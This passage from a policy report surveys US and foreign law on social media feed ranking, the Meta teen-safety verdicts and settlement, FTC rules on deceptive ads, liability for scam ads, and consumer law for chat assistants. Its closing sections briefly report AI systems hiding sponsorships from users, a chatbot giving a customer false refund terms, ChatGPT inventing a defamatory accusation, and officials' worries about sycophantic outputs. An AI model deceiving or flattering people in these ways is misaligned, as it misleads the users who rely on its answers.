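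The legal definition, which Meta (2025) quotes in its complaint against the law, covers feeds that select or prioritise users' posts based even partly on information about the user or their device. It applies whatever the ranking rewards. Unless an exception applies, a feed personalised by survey answers or by clicks therefore needs consent, while a worldwide list of the most-shared posts does not.

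Meta argues that all its feeds reflect its "expressive choices", a phrase from *Moody v. NetChoice*. In that 2024 case, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation of posts as protected speech but left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The trade group NetChoice challenged SB 976 first. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected most of that challenge, partly because First Amendment protection depends on how each company's feed works. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately.

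On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law for any of the three, as MediaPost's *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says* (2026) also reports. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, since banning posts about self-harm is a value judgement. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, a platform shows cat videos because it predicts the user will watch them, not because its management thinks cats are good. His finding that the companies were unlikely to win was not a final ruling, because he was deciding only whether to suspend the law during the case.

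Some feeds do more than reflect users' behavior. X has changed how much replies count in its ranking to reduce ragebait, and Facebook demotes clickbait. These are choices about what people should see. If courts follow Davila's reasoning, an operator that adds quality standards to its ranking may get more constitutional protection than one that only predicts engagement.

A law that ordered platforms to demote false posts would probably face a harder test than SB 976, because courts would have to judge what posts say. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. But misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection, which helps explain why American law regulates accuracy in ads but mainly regulates compulsive use in feeds.

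### Verdicts and orders against Meta

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, Scientific American reports. The verdict held them liable for harming a young woman's health by designing addictive services. The companies asked the judge to overturn it, but the judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). A jury verdict in an injury case can award money, but it does not order a company to change its feed.

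Thousands of similar suits are pending. The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, citing Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reports that the court denied the appeal on 10 August. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

**New Mexico.** On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, display warnings and restrict its AI chatbots for minors (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The measures run for five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). But they apply only to children in New Mexico and have no starting deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. The time limit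 averages about three hours a day, so it restricts only heavy use.

The court order against Meta does not require the company to change its ranking. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post that quotes the order, cites a paragraph granting "no abatement relief" (no order to reduce a public nuisance) over the design of Meta's algorithms. The same judge had found that Meta's platforms contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis.

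On 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion, with a separate Texas deal worth more than $1 billion. The judge approved the main agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

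Under the settlement described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026), under-18s have a default two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts from under-18s and offer them a non-personalised feed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who object that infinite scroll and the default algorithms remain. About $5 billion of the payments depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour.

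Only one of the listed terms directly concerns truth. It forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features, but does not cover false posts or ads. An independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents, which could in principle support the kind of long-run comparison described earlier. But the auditor's job is to check that Meta follows the terms, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

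Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, objects that every user, adults included, must go through age estimation, and that parents can relax the limits only if they receive a lot of information about their children's online lives. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports another complaint that some terms would be unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. For example, the Ninth Circuit in 2025 blocked SB 976's rule on hiding like counts, but Meta has now agreed to hide them, so no court will have to decide whether the states could have forced it to.

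It is also unclear how much payments deter Meta. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) quotes a 2023 slide on which Meta staff wrote, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

No court or regulator has published a measurement of whether these feed rules made what people see more accurate. The American rules are too new to assess, and they don't require anyone to fact-check posts. If teenagers spent less time on Instagram, the limits would have worked as intended, but the posts they saw in those two hours could be as false as before.

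### Deceptive ads and sales claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a practice as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
3. It is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose.

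The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. Under these tests, the earlier vacuum cleaner ad has at least two problems, the invented HEPA filter and the incomplete claim about running time. "Whisper-quiet" is less certain, because a court might treat it as a factual claim about noise or as harmless exaggeration.

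The seller's liability is the same whether a person or a model wrote the ad. The platform's liability is harder to settle, because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's content but not for content they help create.

| How the false claim reaches the customer | Who is liable under US law |
|---|---|
| A seller runs a false ad that a model suggested | The seller |
| A company's own sales assistant makes a false claim | The company |
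| A platform's model adds a false claim to an advertiser's text | The advertiser, and possibly the platform |
| A platform's optimiser shows a scammer's ad to likely victims | The scammer; the platform usually has a defence under Section 230 |

The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam ads that used his likeness. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, because the parties disputed whether Meta's advertising tools had contributed to the ads' content. The argument that they contribute is stronger when a model such as AdLlama writes the text. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar users' claims that Meta had broken its contractual promise to them to act against scam ads, but did bar their other claims, including negligence.

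An optimiser that finds victims makes no statement of its own, so the ban on unfair practices may fit it better than the ban on deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A platform would probably still raise Section 230 as a defence.

The FTC has become more reluctant to hold toolmakers responsible. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews, and obtained an order against the company. In December 2025 it set the order aside, saying the complaint had not shown a violation.

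**Verification and shared losses.** Taiwan requires identity checks and can make platforms jointly liable for losses if they break its anti-fraud rules. A 2025 Australian law allows the government to impose anti-scam duties on platforms, banks and phone companies. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 each, but the platforms that carried the scams don't have to contribute.

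EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that a platform should repay banks that refund fraud victims if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The agreement also requires companies that advertise financial services on very large platforms to show that they have permission to offer those services.

Platforms could lose money on scam ads if they had to repay part of victims' losses. In the earlier auction, showing the fake investment scheme to a trusting viewer, who had a 1.5% chance of signing up, was worth 30 cents. If each victim lost $2,000 and the platform had to repay a tenth, the expected cost of that view would be 1.5% × $200 = $3, ten times what it earns. A system that finds victims more accurately would then lose more money on each scam ad. But under the EU agreement, the platform owes nothing for fraud it doesn't know about, so it still profits from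 the first victims.

Verification identifies who placed an ad but doesn't establish whether its claims are true. It is the only rule discussed here whose effects have been measured. As described earlier, scam ads fell where governments required identity checks, and Meta's system moved some of those ads to other countries.

### What consumer law covers for chat assistants

Consumer law applies most clearly when an assistant sells something. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 because its website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. US consumer law also treats an ad as deceptive if it looks like impartial advice. An operator could therefore break the law if its flight-booking assistant hides a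 sponsorship, as most models did in the earlier experiments, even if the assistant makes no false claim about any flight.

Developers must also be truthful about their products. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, although the detector was 53% accurate in a test on general writing. A developer that advertises an assistant's answers as reliable takes a similar risk.

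The law is least developed for wrong or flattering answers that aren't meant to sell anything. ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users that the model could be wrong. A general warning may therefore protect a developer even if tuning has made the model's errors more common.

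State officials have begun to treat sycophancy as a consumer problem. In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might violate state law, and asked for independent audits. The letter has no legal force, but the audits would test directly for such outputs. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The law sets no standard for the accuracy of the companion's answers.

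Courts also haven't settled whether those answers count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat the output of Character.AI's companions as speech in a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide the question in that case. No regulator has published a comparison of an assistant's accuracy before and after these rules took effect.
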